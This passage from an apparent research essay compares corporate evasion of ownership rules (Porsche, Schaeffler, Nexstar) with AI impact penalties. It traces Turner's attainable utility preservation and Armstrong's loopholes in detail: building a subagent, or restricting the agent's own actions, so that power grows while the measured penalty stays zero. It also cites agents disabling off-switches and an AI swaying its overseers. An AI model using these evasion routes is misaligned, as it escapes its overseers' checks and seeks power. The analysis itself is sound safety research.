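Porsche exercised some of its options in December 2008 and January 2009, raising its holding from 42.6% to 50.76%. A measure that counted only shares had therefore understated its power in October, but counting the options as well, for a total of 74.1%, would have overstated it. Porsche wanted a domination agreement, a contract that lets one company direct another. Approving one required three quarters of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. Lower Saxony's fifth of the votes was an obstacle, and a special law let the state block a takeover however many shares the bidder owned.

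Porsche never got its agreement. Its debts forced it to look for new money in 2009, and Volkswagen bought 49.9% of its car-making business that December and the rest by 2012. But the holding company, Porsche SE, kept a majority of Volkswagen's ordinary shares. Each company ended up owning a large part of the other, so no single percentage describes who controlled whom.

### Schaeffler and Continental

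BaFin had ruled on a similar technique two months before Porsche's announcement. The Schaeffler Group, a car parts maker, owned just under 3% of Continental, a much larger maker of tyres and parts. According to Kammel, in *The Dilemma of Blind Spots in Capital Markets*, Schaeffler added a cash-settled swap with the investment bank Merrill Lynch between March and May 2008, covering about 28% of Continental's shares. The swap paid Schaeffler in cash if the share price rose and cost it money if the price fell. By the time Schaeffler made its position public, that position had grown to almost 36%. On 21 August BaFin concluded that Schaeffler had broken no disclosure rule.

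Zetzsche (2009), in *Hidden Ownership in Europe*, disagreed. He argued that the swap was covered by an existing provision of European law on shares that one party holds on behalf of another. If he was right, the rules did count this channel of influence, and the regulator, BaFin, read them too narrowly. BaFin could have reinterpreted the rule after seeing how Schaeffler had used it, but did not. Zetzsche also thought that weak enforcement helped explain why Schaeffler took the risk.

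After August, any investor could have worked out that Porsche might be doing the same, and some did. Kammel reports that analysts, including one at Morgan Stanley in early October, had warned against playing "billionaire's poker" with Porsche. But investors still couldn't tell how much Porsche held this way, and many funds went on betting that Volkswagen's share price would fall.

### Counting contracts by their effect

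Germany was slow to respond. Its parliament had passed a law on financial disclosure in June 2008, before either case became public, and when the law took effect in March 2009 it still did not cover cash-settled options. By then, British regulators had written rules to cover them, due to start that September.

In February 2011 the German parliament approved a much broader disclosure rule. Investors would have to report any instrument whose structure "enables" them to acquire existing voting shares, once their combined holdings reached 5%. The bill's two examples were instruments that include a right or an obligation to acquire shares, and instruments whose seller could hedge by holding the shares. That kind of hedging had made Porsche's options useful. A 2013 EU directive took a similar approach, covering instruments with much the same economic effect as a right to acquire shares, whether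 or not they are settled in cash.

The new rule covers contracts according to what they make possible, instead of adding one more instrument to a list. If a rule names only cash-settled options, lawyers can design a contract that is almost a cash-settled option, so the nearest unblocked strategy is very similar to the blocked one. The broader rule covers many of these similar contracts too, but it is vague. Gibson Dunn warned that investors might now have to disclose ordinary arrangements, such as a shareholder's promise to accept a bid, much earlier than before, which would make legitimate takeovers riskier. A regulator can decide what "enables" means in doubtful cases one contract at a time, but designers who want to write the same test into an AI system's objective would have to settle the meaning in advance or train a model to judge it.

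Before the rules took effect, Gibson Dunn predicted that the reform would end stealth takeovers of the kind Porsche and Schaeffler had attempted and make other circumvention harder. Allen and colleagues give some reason for caution about enforcement. From 2016 to 2018, BaFin opened 647 investigations into market manipulation, a different offence, and these led to only 21 convictions after a full trial.

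### The 39% television cap

The American rule did limit ownership. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, barred any one owner's commercial stations from reaching more than 39% of the country's television households. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that repeals the cap, traces how the measure developed.

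From 1941 the FCC limited the number of stations one owner could have, at first to three, then to five, seven and finally twelve. A station in New York reaches far more people than one in a small town, so an owner could grow by concentrating on big cities. In 1985 the FCC therefore added a second limit based on audience reach, initially 25% of households. In 1996 Congress had the FCC raise that limit to 35% and dropped the limit on the number of stations. The 39% figure dates from 2004.

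The FCC counted only half the households in a UHF station's market toward the reach limit, because UHF stations, which broadcast on channel 14 and above, had weaker analogue signals than VHF stations. This discount was reasonable in 1985, but full-power stations finished moving to digital broadcasting in 2009, and UHF signals are now at least as good as VHF signals. Under the discount, an owner with only UHF stations could reach 78% of households and be counted as reaching 39%. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it in 2017, reasoning that it could not sensibly change the discount without reconsidering the cap.

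This gap was written into the rule and grew when the technology changed, so nobody had to search for it. The measure also erred in the other direction by counting every household in a market as reached, including those that never watched the station.

### Stations that someone else owns

Nexstar, the largest owner of American television stations, had a national reach of 39.2% in April 2024 with the discount applied. This did not necessarily break the rule, which made an exception for owners whose reach grew with the population. In its publicity, Nexstar gave a figure of more than 68%, which included its partners' stations. The most important partner was Mission Broadcasting, a private company owned by two people. Nexstar ran, or helped to run, all 29 of Mission's full-power stations.

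The FCC's *Consent to Assign the License of WADL(TV), Mount Clemens, Michigan* (2024) describes such an arrangement at a station in Detroit that Mission wanted to buy for $75 million. Mission would own the licence, and Nexstar would guarantee its bank loans. Nexstar would also sell all the advertising, set the rates and keep 30% of the revenue. It would negotiate with cable companies on the station's behalf, collect a monthly fee of $155,500 for its services and hold an option to buy the station later. The FCC's staff approved the purchase with conditions.

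Nexstar had to include Mission's revenue and assets in its financial accounts because, under accounting rules, it had a controlling financial interest in Mission. Nexstar was therefore already publishing results based on a richer measure of its influence than the test used for the television cap.

The FCC can look past the named licence holder if it finds that another company really controls a station. In March 2024 it reached a preliminary conclusion that Nexstar controlled the programming, staff and finances of WPIX, Mission's station in New York, and had therefore exceeded the cap. Communications Daily (2024) reported that the FCC had never before proposed a fine for breaching the national limit. TV Technology's *FCC Fines Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting for Station Ownership Violations in WPIX Investigation* reports that the proposed fine for Nexstar was $1,224,790. Nexstar, with annual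 revenue of about $5 billion, takes in that much in a little over two hours. The other proposed remedy would have hurt more, because it required Mission to sell WPIX to an unconnected buyer or Nexstar to buy it and give up other stations. Nexstar replied that the whole notice was unlawful, as TV Technology's *Nexstar Disputes FCC $1.2M Fine, Order to Sell WPIX* reports. A preliminary finding does not prove evasion, and the FCC limited its conclusions to the facts of that one relationship.

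### Changing the rule itself

Companies can also ask regulators to remove the cap. TV Technology's *FCC Votes to Modify TV Station Ownership Caps* reports that broadcasters had lobbied against the ownership caps for decades. Their trade association, NAB (2025), told the FCC that the cap kept its members from reaching the size they need to pay for local news. On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted 2 to 1 to repeal the cap and judge each merger on its merits. The repeal is due to take effect on 11 January 2027 (FCC, 2026).

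Repealing the cap is not evasion, and the case for it has some force. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) pointed out that streaming services, which face no such limit, reach over 80% of American adults. In its draft order, it argues that national reach is a poor guide to a station group's market power or negotiating leverage. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) says an earlier ownership rule contributed to the collapse of local newspapers by keeping out investment until it was too late.

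In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) draws the opposite lesson from newspapers. The largest chains' share of the industry grew from a third to 70%, and over roughly the same period the country lost more than 3,300 papers. Neither argument separates the effect of ownership from the internet's effect on advertising, so newspapers are weak evidence for either side.

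Gomez's main objection is legal. Carr relies on a 2002 court decision, which held that an earlier cap set by Congress was only a starting point for the FCC's own reviews. Gomez replies that Congress changed the law in 2004, when it set the cap at 39%, removed it from the FCC's regular reviews and gave owners who exceeded it two years to sell stations. In her view, only Congress can now change it. Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) reports that Olivia Trusty, who voted for repeal, accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" on the law. Free Press, a campaign group, has said it will sue.

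An AI system that could influence the people who maintain its power penalty could use the same tactic. It might tell them, perhaps correctly, that the measure was out of date. Designers would find this harder to deal with than a hidden subagent, because they ought to fix a bad measure no matter who points out the fault.

Television mergers are also subject to antitrust law, which has its own test of market power and is enforced separately from the FCC's cap. In March 2026 the FCC waived the cap so that Nexstar could buy Tegna, a rival group. Several states and the satellite company DirecTV sued under antitrust law, and a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against further integration of the two companies.

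Case-by-case review could in principle consider every form of influence, including those a percentage cap doesn't measure, but it also gives more power to the reviewer. Roll Call notes that Carr has suggested using the same public-interest standard to review the licences of broadcasters whose programmes the Trump administration finds objectionable. A reviewer can also leave out relevant effects. Opponents of consolidation say that bigger station groups will charge cable and satellite companies more to carry their channels, and that viewers will pay for it. According to Gomez, the repeal order leaves that question to merger reviews or a separate rulemaking, but in the Nexstar and Tegna review the FCC's staff had declined to consider it on the grounds that it belonged in a general rulemaking.

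## Attainable utility preservation and its successive repairs

A power penalty can't respond to evasion as a court or regulator can, so its designers have to get the measure right in advance. The most developed attempt is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner introduced in 2018 and revised over the next two years while a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Turner wrote down each flaw that he or others found and what he changed in response, so readers can see fairly clearly what happens when a capable designer keeps improving a measure of power.

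### What the formula charges for

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, score each action as

score = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable utility ÷ total attainable utility after doing nothing)

The total change covers every auxiliary goal, counts gains and losses alike, and compares taking the action with standing still for one step.

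Suppose a warehouse robot has three auxiliary goals and is deciding whether to pick up a master key. The key would open more rooms, but holding it would make boxes harder to grip.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable utility after doing nothing | After picking up the key | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit many rooms | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Keep the battery charged | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stack boxes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
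| Total | 20 | 22 | 4 |

The total change is 4 out of 20, or 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot's penalty for picking up the key is about 0.13, so the key has to be worth more than that to its task. If the formula compared only the two totals, the loss on stacking boxes would cancel part of the gain on visiting rooms, and the penalty would be half as large.

Dividing by the total removes the effect of arbitrary units. If the designers multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, both numbers in the fraction would grow tenfold and the penalty would stay the same.

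Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for becoming more capable as well as for becoming less so. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that expects its designers to shut it down. Once it is off, it can achieve nothing, so hiding from the designers would improve its prospects on almost every goal. If only losses were penalized, the agent could hide without penalty.

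### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time or stands still. In four of them the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. They deducted 2 points for a particular side effect, but the agent never saw the deduction. They generated thirty auxiliary goals at random, so these contained no information about which side effects mattered.

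They also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones it needed. The table leaves out relative reachability, an older method they tested for comparison.

| Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | The agent with no penalty |
| Bumping into a person | The agent with no penalty |
| Disabling an off-switch | The agent with no penalty, and versions that looked only one step ahead, compared with the starting state or charged only for losses |
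| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | The version that compared with never having acted |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | The version that compared with the starting state |

The complete method passed all five tests. In the off-switch test, the agent had to give up the reward to pass, because it could reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

In the vase test, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. If nobody had acted, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. An agent that compares the present with that outcome is penalized for as long as the vase is intact, so it rescues the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back. The complete method instead compares, at each step, the effects of acting now with those of not acting now, so it penalizes the rescue only once.

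Looking one step ahead caused a different problem in the off-switch test. If a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each later step is worth 0.996 times the one before, staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that disables the switch now can attain 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step and attain 249. The formula therefore gives a gain of 1, although avoiding shutdown is worth 250. The complete method corrects this by comparing "disable the switch, then wait" with "keep waiting", which ends with the agent off.

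In separate tests, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* also found that agents disabled an off-switch when the penalty covered only losses, but left it alone when the penalty covered gains too. However, penalizing gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

In the crate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent's abilities at different goals tend to rise and fall together. If that holds more widely, designers don't have to list every channel of influence, which is the method's main attraction as a measure of power. A new channel would probably change the agent's ability at some of the auxiliary goals.

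The agents that passed had perfect models of their surroundings and planned nine steps ahead, which is a thorough search in worlds with only dozens of states. But the agents could not build things, buy things or persuade anyone, and their worlds were much closer to noughts and crosses than to the rich domains in which Yudkowsky expects an optimizer to find a way around a prohibition.

### One random goal in SafeLife

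*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward.

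The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how high it could raise that number, and then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing its ability to raise it. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

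| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These figures vary between runs. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalty left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues also compared the method with a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. The cruder penalty prevented more side effects on the second and third tasks, but on the fourth it usually left the agent with no reward.

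Measuring with four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results here than measuring with one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. They had no firm explanation, but one possibility is that the agent estimated its ability at the extra goals badly, since they found that more complicated auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. The extra goals would then have added more noise than information.

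SafeLife also provides only indirect evidence about power. It has nothing like an off-switch or people the agent could overpower, and the researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. They noted as a further limit that an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing its own abilities.

SafeLife's world was complicated, but the search in it was not very strong. The penalty raised the agent's reward by 11%, which would have been impossible if the agent without a penalty had already found the best possible plan. The gridworld experiments searched thoroughly, but in a very simple world, so neither environment tested a strong optimizer in a world with many routes to power.

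### Survival as a measure of power

In 2020 Turner considered that combination in theory, imagining an agent that could instantly work out the best plan for any goal. He began with survival as the only auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Survival looked like a good proxy for power, because an agent could use money, copies of itself and control over people to stay on. The formula seemed to penalize all the familiar catastrophes if it compared the agent's prospects a week later instead of one step later.

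Turner then found a loophole. The agent could build a device that checks the agent's behaviour for attempts to survive. If the device detects one, it holds the agent's chances of survival to what they were before. The agent can then gain any amount of power for its real task.

The trick works because attainable utility depends on what would happen if the agent pursued survival, and the device interferes only in that case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking over a data centre would raise the agent's attainable survival score from 100 to 180 and its attainable task score from 10 to 90. Without the device, the penalty is 80 ÷ 100 × λ. With it, the survival score stays at 100, so the penalty is zero, but the task score still rises to 90.

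### Four repairs

Turner's answer was to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its task, so measuring its ability at that task should capture any power worth having. In the example, the penalty for the takeover would now be 80 ÷ 10 × λ, ten times as large as before. A device that reduced this measure would have to hold the agent back at its real task, which would defeat the purpose of gaining power.

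One objection is that the agent maximizes its task reward minus the penalty, so its ability to achieve this combined objective might increase greatly while its measured ability to achieve the task stayed the same. Turner replied that the combined score can never exceed the task score, because the penalty is subtracted from it. Limiting how well the agent could do at the task therefore also limits how well it could do at the combined objective.

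The change created a new problem, because attainable utility includes the reward an action earns immediately. A robot rewarded for making paperclips would incur a penalty for each one, even if making it left the robot no more powerful. Turner therefore compared only the reward the agent could expect to earn after the action. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if the agent can safely grab as much reward as possible in a single step.

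The next problem was that the formula divided the penalty by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the penalty shrank as the agent grew more powerful. Turner also thought the last improvements in score take the most power. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the best possible score by being more useful, but getting from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking resources from people.

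He proposed dividing instead by the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Suppose a very capable agent can attain 0.990 if it acts and 0.989 if it waits. Under the old scale, the difference of 0.001 produces a penalty of about 0.001 × λ. Under the new scale, the penalty is (0.001 ÷ 0.001) × λ, which is the full λ. If the agent would lose nothing by waiting, it does nothing.

Finally, Turner stopped charging for losses. Some rewards are available only once, and collecting them reduces what the agent can earn later. A cautious agent will also pass up chances to become more capable, and there is no reason to penalize that. The formula became

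score = task reward − λ × (increase in future attainable reward compared with doing nothing ÷ cost of doing nothing)

where the increase counts as zero if the agent's prospects have fallen.

This is a purer penalty on power than the original, but it no longer does what the experiments tested. An agent that breaks a vase on its way to the goal receives no penalty unless breaking the vase improves its prospects. The original formula would have penalized the agent for losing the ability to do anything with the vase.

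### The off-switch again

Turner tested the final formula in the off-switch gridworld. With the original one-step formula, the agent disabled the switch for every λ up to 1. That formula barely penalized disabling the switch, and its only large penalty was for finishing the level, because the agent could achieve no auxiliary goal after that. Finishing earned a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ, so the agent gained from it whenever λ was below 1. With the final formula, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. Finishing the level was no longer penalized, but each step along the best route to the goal could be penalized by up to λ, and eight penalties of 0.125 are enough to cancel a reward of 1.

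The result suggests that the repairs work together, at least in the simplest case. It provides little evidence about loopholes, because the gridworld contained nothing from which to build a device. Turner left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments and called for experiments to find out.

He also proposed that designers choose λ by starting with a very high value and lowering it until the agent did something useful. He argued that this would be safe if the formula penalized every catastrophic plan at least, say, ten times as heavily as the most disruptive plan they wanted the agent to carry out. That guarantee would fail if the formula gave even one catastrophic plan too small a penalty.

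Even with a good measure, designers might not keep λ high enough. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Turner predicted that competing firms would be tempted to allow their systems slightly more impact than their rivals did. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically instead of leaving the choice to designers, raising it after each observed failure and lowering it after safe actions. This requires failures that people can observe and survive.

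### What doing nothing means

All the versions compare acting with doing nothing, and Turner expected the next loopholes to appear in that comparison. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a robot standing in a room, but a robot driving a car will crash if it lets go of the wheel. The formula therefore penalizes steering as a large change at every moment.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a related case with Turner. An agent has to open a door to leave a house, and wind will then blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. But once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the original formula penalizes the agent for preventing it. Comparing longer stretches of time doesn't solve the problem, because the formula may then penalize the agent once for opening the door and again for closing it. Turner said he did not yet know of a clean solution.

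Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a more serious weakness, which Turner says someone called Ofer had pointed out first. An agent could cancel all its later penalties by building a second machine to restrict the agent. Armstrong argued that, in general, an agent able to limit its own future actions can change the formula's estimate of what it could achieve. The survival device exploited the same weakness. Switching to the agent's own task had blocked that device but did not remove the weakness.

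### Fixable flaws or a moving gap

In 2020, Turner didn't think the remaining problem was fatal. He recalled that critics had repeatedly said some flaw doomed the method, and that the flaw had usually turned out to be a design choice he could change. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from a run of past ones. For example, after four successes in four attempts, it gives a five in six chance that the next attempt will succeed.

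The rule treats all the attempts as alike, but some flaws in a measure are harder to fix than others. Designers tend to find and fix the easy ones first, so those that remain are probably harder. Turner accepted that the problem of the second machine remained after the other repairs, but he considered this only weak evidence that it was hard to solve.

Two of the four repairs, ignoring immediate reward and no longer penalizing losses, corrected overcounts that had made the agent too timid to be useful. The other two, using the agent's own task and rescaling the penalty, corrected undercounts that had let it gain power with too little penalty. Only the second pair bears on whether an optimizer can evade the penalty, and two successes are limited evidence.

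Alternatively, each repair may have moved the gap somewhere else, from the choice of auxiliary goal to the definition of inaction. This reading fits the record better, although it doesn't prove that the process could never end. The repairs did make evasion harder, since an agent under the final formula can no longer shield one irrelevant ability and carry on as before. But closing some loopholes achieves little if a single remaining one gives the agent most of the power it wants.

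Turner himself became less hopeful. In the AXRP interview, he said he was leaning towards thinking there is no clean way to stop a very capable agent from wanting power while it still maximizes a utility function. He also said he wouldn't call a capable agent of this kind corrigible (willing to let people correct it), partly because the penalty does little to prevent manipulation. In the introduction to his 2022 dissertation, he says he presents no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

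Other researchers still use the method as one component among several. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives, placing obedience to shutdown and honesty above a version of Turner's penalty, and that penalty above the task. Nayebi says the main remaining difficulty is learning accurate proxies for these objectives, so here too the risk lies in the measure.

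### If reward is not the goal

In 2022 Turner rejected an assumption behind this line of work, that a system trained with a reward function will pursue that reward as its goal. He added notices to his earlier essays calling this a misconception. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may never make the reward signal its goal, just as a person who enjoys pizza need not care about activity in their brain's reward circuits.

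The argument concerned a family of training methods that includes the one used in SafeLife. It applies much less to the gridworld agents that passed all five tests, because they calculated each plan's penalized score and chose the plan with the highest. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed even about training, maintaining that a broad range of learning algorithms do optimize reward. Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that training could produce a system that seeks reward, because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement training begins. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce such a system.

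If Turner is right, a penalty used in training may leave fewer loopholes to worry about, because the trained system isn't searching for plans with low measured power. It has learned habits that kept the penalty low in the situations it met, but those habits might not carry over to a situation that offers a new route to power. His most important repair would also lose its justification. That repair measures an agent's power by its ability at its assigned task, which makes sense only if the agent is pursuing that task. A system that had learned some other goal could become much better at pursuing it, and the formula would count that improvement only to the extent that it also helped with the assigned task.

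## A second machine that the penalty does not count

An agent that searches for plans with low measured power, as Turner's gridworld agents did, can get around attainable utility preservation by building a second machine to do the work. None of Turner's repairs prevented this. Stuart Armstrong worked out the details on paper, using a maze small enough for a reader to check each step.

### A short route and a long one

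*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot in a maze with two buttons. It earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get the red button pressed. The designers calculate how well the robot could achieve this goal if it tried, and they penalize any increase. Pressing the red button has no effect on the maze, but it stands for something the designers want the robot to be unable to do.

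Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor. Armstrong doesn't specify its value, but this example uses 0.95. The agent starts eight steps from the red button, so its attainable utility for that goal is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The penalty is zero as long as the agent stays at least eight steps from the button.

The short route to the blue button takes nine turns but passes beside the red one. From there the agent could press the red button in one step, for a score of 0.95, so one turn on that square adds 0.29 to the unweighted penalty. A winding corridor avoids the area and takes 28 turns. If the designers give the penalty a high weight, the corridor is the best the agent can do alone.

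The parts of a second robot lie within the agent's reach. Once the agent has assembled it, this subagent can take the short route.

| Plan | Turns until a robot presses the blue button | Value of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks the winding corridor | 28 | 0.24 |
| The subagent takes the short route, ignoring building time | 9 | 0.63 |
| The same, after 10 turns of building | 19 | 0.38 |
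| The same, after 19 turns of building | 28 | 0.24 |

The subagent is therefore worth building if the work takes fewer than 19 turns and doesn't add to the penalty.

The corridor ends in a one-way door, which cuts the agent off from the red button just before it reaches the blue one. Armstrong also considers the maze without that door. The last stretch of the corridor then brings the agent within four steps of the red button, and the penalties along it add up to 0.37. With a weight of 1, that is more than the 0.24 the agent would earn, so an agent on its own would do best not to move. A subagent could still press the blue button without any penalty.

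### Why the penalty stays at zero

When the subagent stands beside the red button, it can press the button in one step. The agent is still at the start, eight steps away, so its own attainable utility is still 0.66. The penalty is calculated only from what the agent could achieve, not from what the subagent could do.

This works only if the agent programs the subagent carefully. To estimate attainable utility, the designers imagine that the agent drops its task and does everything it can to get the red button pressed. If the subagent helped in that case, the estimate would rise. The agent therefore programs the subagent to stand still until it is clear that the agent has not set off for the red button. In the imagined case, the subagent never moves, so the agent still needs eight steps. In reality, the agent stays put and the subagent sets off for the blue button.

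The order of construction also matters. In Armstrong's account, the agent programs the subagent as early as possible, makes the program hard to change and attaches the legs last. If the agent could still reprogram the subagent when it was almost finished, the agent could send it to the red button, and the penalty would count this as a new ability.

One reader objected that the rule is circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on the best plan for pressing the red button, and that plan depends on how the subagent behaves. Armstrong replied that the agent wrote the subagent's program, so it knows the program and can work out the result. In this maze, the agent could program the subagent to get out of the way whenever the agent moves. Walking towards the red button would then always be the best way to press it, so the subagent could tell from the agent's first step which case it was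 in.

The agent may not need to write such a rule. In another exchange, Armstrong suggested giving the subagent the agent's own objective, including a penalty that still applies to the agent's power rather than the subagent's. The subagent would then have a reason to keep the agent's score steady, by helping or hindering the agent as needed, but nothing in the objective would limit the subagent's own power.

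### Giving up control

The subagent must also ignore some orders. Suppose it is beside the red button and would obey if the agent shouted "go south". The agent could then best get the button pressed by shouting, so its attainable utility would jump to 0.95 and the penalty would apply. The penalty therefore covers a subagent that the agent fully controls, and the agent has to give up some of that control to avoid it.

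Former presidents whose successors stopped obeying them lost much of what they had hoped to keep. The agent loses less, because the subagent keeps pursuing the same task without orders. The agent would lose more by giving up control in a world it did not understand well, since it could not later correct a mistake in the subagent's program, but in Armstrong's maze it knows everything in advance.

The obvious repair is to count the subagent's abilities as well as the agent's. Armstrong explains why this is hard by replacing the subagent with a boulder, which the agent sets rolling down the short route, past the red button and on to the blue one. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, because its momentum carries it straight on. But a subagent with a fixed program can't turn south either, because the laws of physics determine its path too. Counting the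 subagent's abilities but not the boulder's therefore requires defining what it means for a machine to be able to do something it will never do.

Designers could ask what the machine would do with a different program. That would count the robot, but it would also count every ordinary computer nearby, since a computer can run almost any program. Alternatively, they could hold the agent responsible for whatever its creations do. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people have no simple rule for this even for each other. If a couple's son breaks a vase, whether the parents are responsible depends on his age, among other things. The commenter concluded that a robust measure would have to include specific facts about the environment.

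### Two ways of doing nothing

The maze so far uses a fixed inaction baseline, which compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This baseline still limits the subagent somewhat. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short route, so that any robot going that way must step on it. Once the subagent sets off, the agent could get the button pressed just by waiting. The agent's attainable utility would rise every turn until it reached 1, and with the same discount factor the penalties would total about 1.42 before weighting, more than twice the value of the task. If the penalty weight is high, the subagent has to take the long route.

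The subagent may therefore approach the red button but not press it, while the agent may not even approach it. The designers wanted to limit what the agent was able to do, but the penalty now limits only what the subagent actually does. This could still be useful if the auxiliary goals covered everything that mattered. But an agent could gain a great deal of power through a subagent that never used it in the forbidden ways.

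A small change to the red button weakens the limit further. Armstrong supposes that the auxiliary reward arrives only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then walk over the button, as long as it pauses there for one extra turn to make the number even. The agent could not do this itself without a penalty, because its attainable utility depends on what it could do if it were trying to earn the auxiliary reward, and in that case it would not take the extra turn.

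The stepwise inaction baseline places no lasting limit on the subagent. It compares each action only with doing nothing on that turn, so the penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing. Once the subagent is running, the agent can do nothing forever, and the penalty will stay at zero whatever the subagent does. Armstrong says in a companion post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure under this baseline.

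Only building the subagent could still cause a penalty. To avoid this, the agent builds it beside itself, where it does not affect the agent's path to the red button, and programs it to do nothing for its first two turns and anything after that. More generally, the subagent would adjust its behaviour to keep the agent's score constant until the agent had clearly shown that it was not pursuing the auxiliary goal.

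Armstrong's first version of the example shows how much power this could allow. The agent moves along a corridor lined with squares that permanently give any robot the ability to teleport, and a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. Alone, the agent zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest of these squares. With a subagent, it doesn't need to walk anywhere, because the subagent can step onto the nearest square and teleport to the blue button. The designers had chosen the penalty to keep the agent from becoming that powerful.

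Turner's full method also considers what would happen if the agent then waited, which makes it less vulnerable than this suggests. The agent really does wait after building the subagent, so the subagent can't distinguish the imagined wait from the real one and has to keep the agent's score constant in both. Armstrong treats this as a fixed inaction baseline that begins when the subagent is created. If the designers imagined the agent following any policy other than its real one, the subagent could detect the difference and would be unrestricted again.

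### Which penalties survive

A penalty on losing abilities works much better than a penalty on gaining them. Armstrong moves the red button to 15 steps from the agent, so that the agent's attainable utility is 0.46, and supposes that the agent must give its legs to the subagent. If the subagent is independent and never goes to the red button, the agent can no longer get it pressed, and its attainable utility drops to zero. If the subagent presses the button, the agent's attainable utility also falls to zero, because the button gives its reward only once.

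An obedient subagent solves the problem. The agent can order it onto the red button at any time, so the score stays up even when the agent sends it to the blue button instead. But the two together still have the ability that the designers wanted to preserve, so the agent has not really evaded the penalty.

Turner's original formula covered both gains and losses. To satisfy it, the subagent must follow orders, but slowly. If the agent began eight steps from the red button, the subagent must stay close enough to reach it in eight turns when ordered, but never get there sooner. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash while always carrying a bank card.

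His results also depend on whether the penalty refers to a particular agent. He calls a measure "indexical" if its value depends on whose abilities it measures, and "non-indexical" if it describes the world without regard to who acted. The table gives his conclusions.

| What the penalty covers | Stepwise baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Fails | Survives |
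| Losses in this agent's abilities | Fails | Survives |
| Gains in this agent's abilities | Fails | Mostly fails |

Armstrong applies these results to three existing proposals under the fixed baseline. One is his own earlier "twenty billion questions", which is meant to keep a very large number of variables about the world from changing. An agent under that penalty could build a subagent but would not escape the penalty by doing so. The same is true under relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach states of the world that it could have reached. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent could probably build the subagent, and that would mostly neutralize the penalty. The difference matters because attainable utility preservation was meant to limit power, while relative reachability was meant to prevent side effects by preserving the agent's options.

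More auxiliary goals would help somewhat under the fixed baseline, since each goal adds something the subagent must leave unchanged. Armstrong thought a rich enough set would turn the method into something like twenty billion questions and probably stop the agent from doing anything. Turner disagreed, and gave the example of a very broad set of rewards based on what a camera sees. Under a stepwise baseline without a waiting period, extra goals make the subagent harder to build but do not restrict it once it is running.

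### Evasion without a subagent

The agent does not need the second machine. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, the agent makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then take the short route to the blue button itself. It cannot turn towards the red button as it passes, so its attainable utility does not rise. Armstrong has compared such restrictions to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens.

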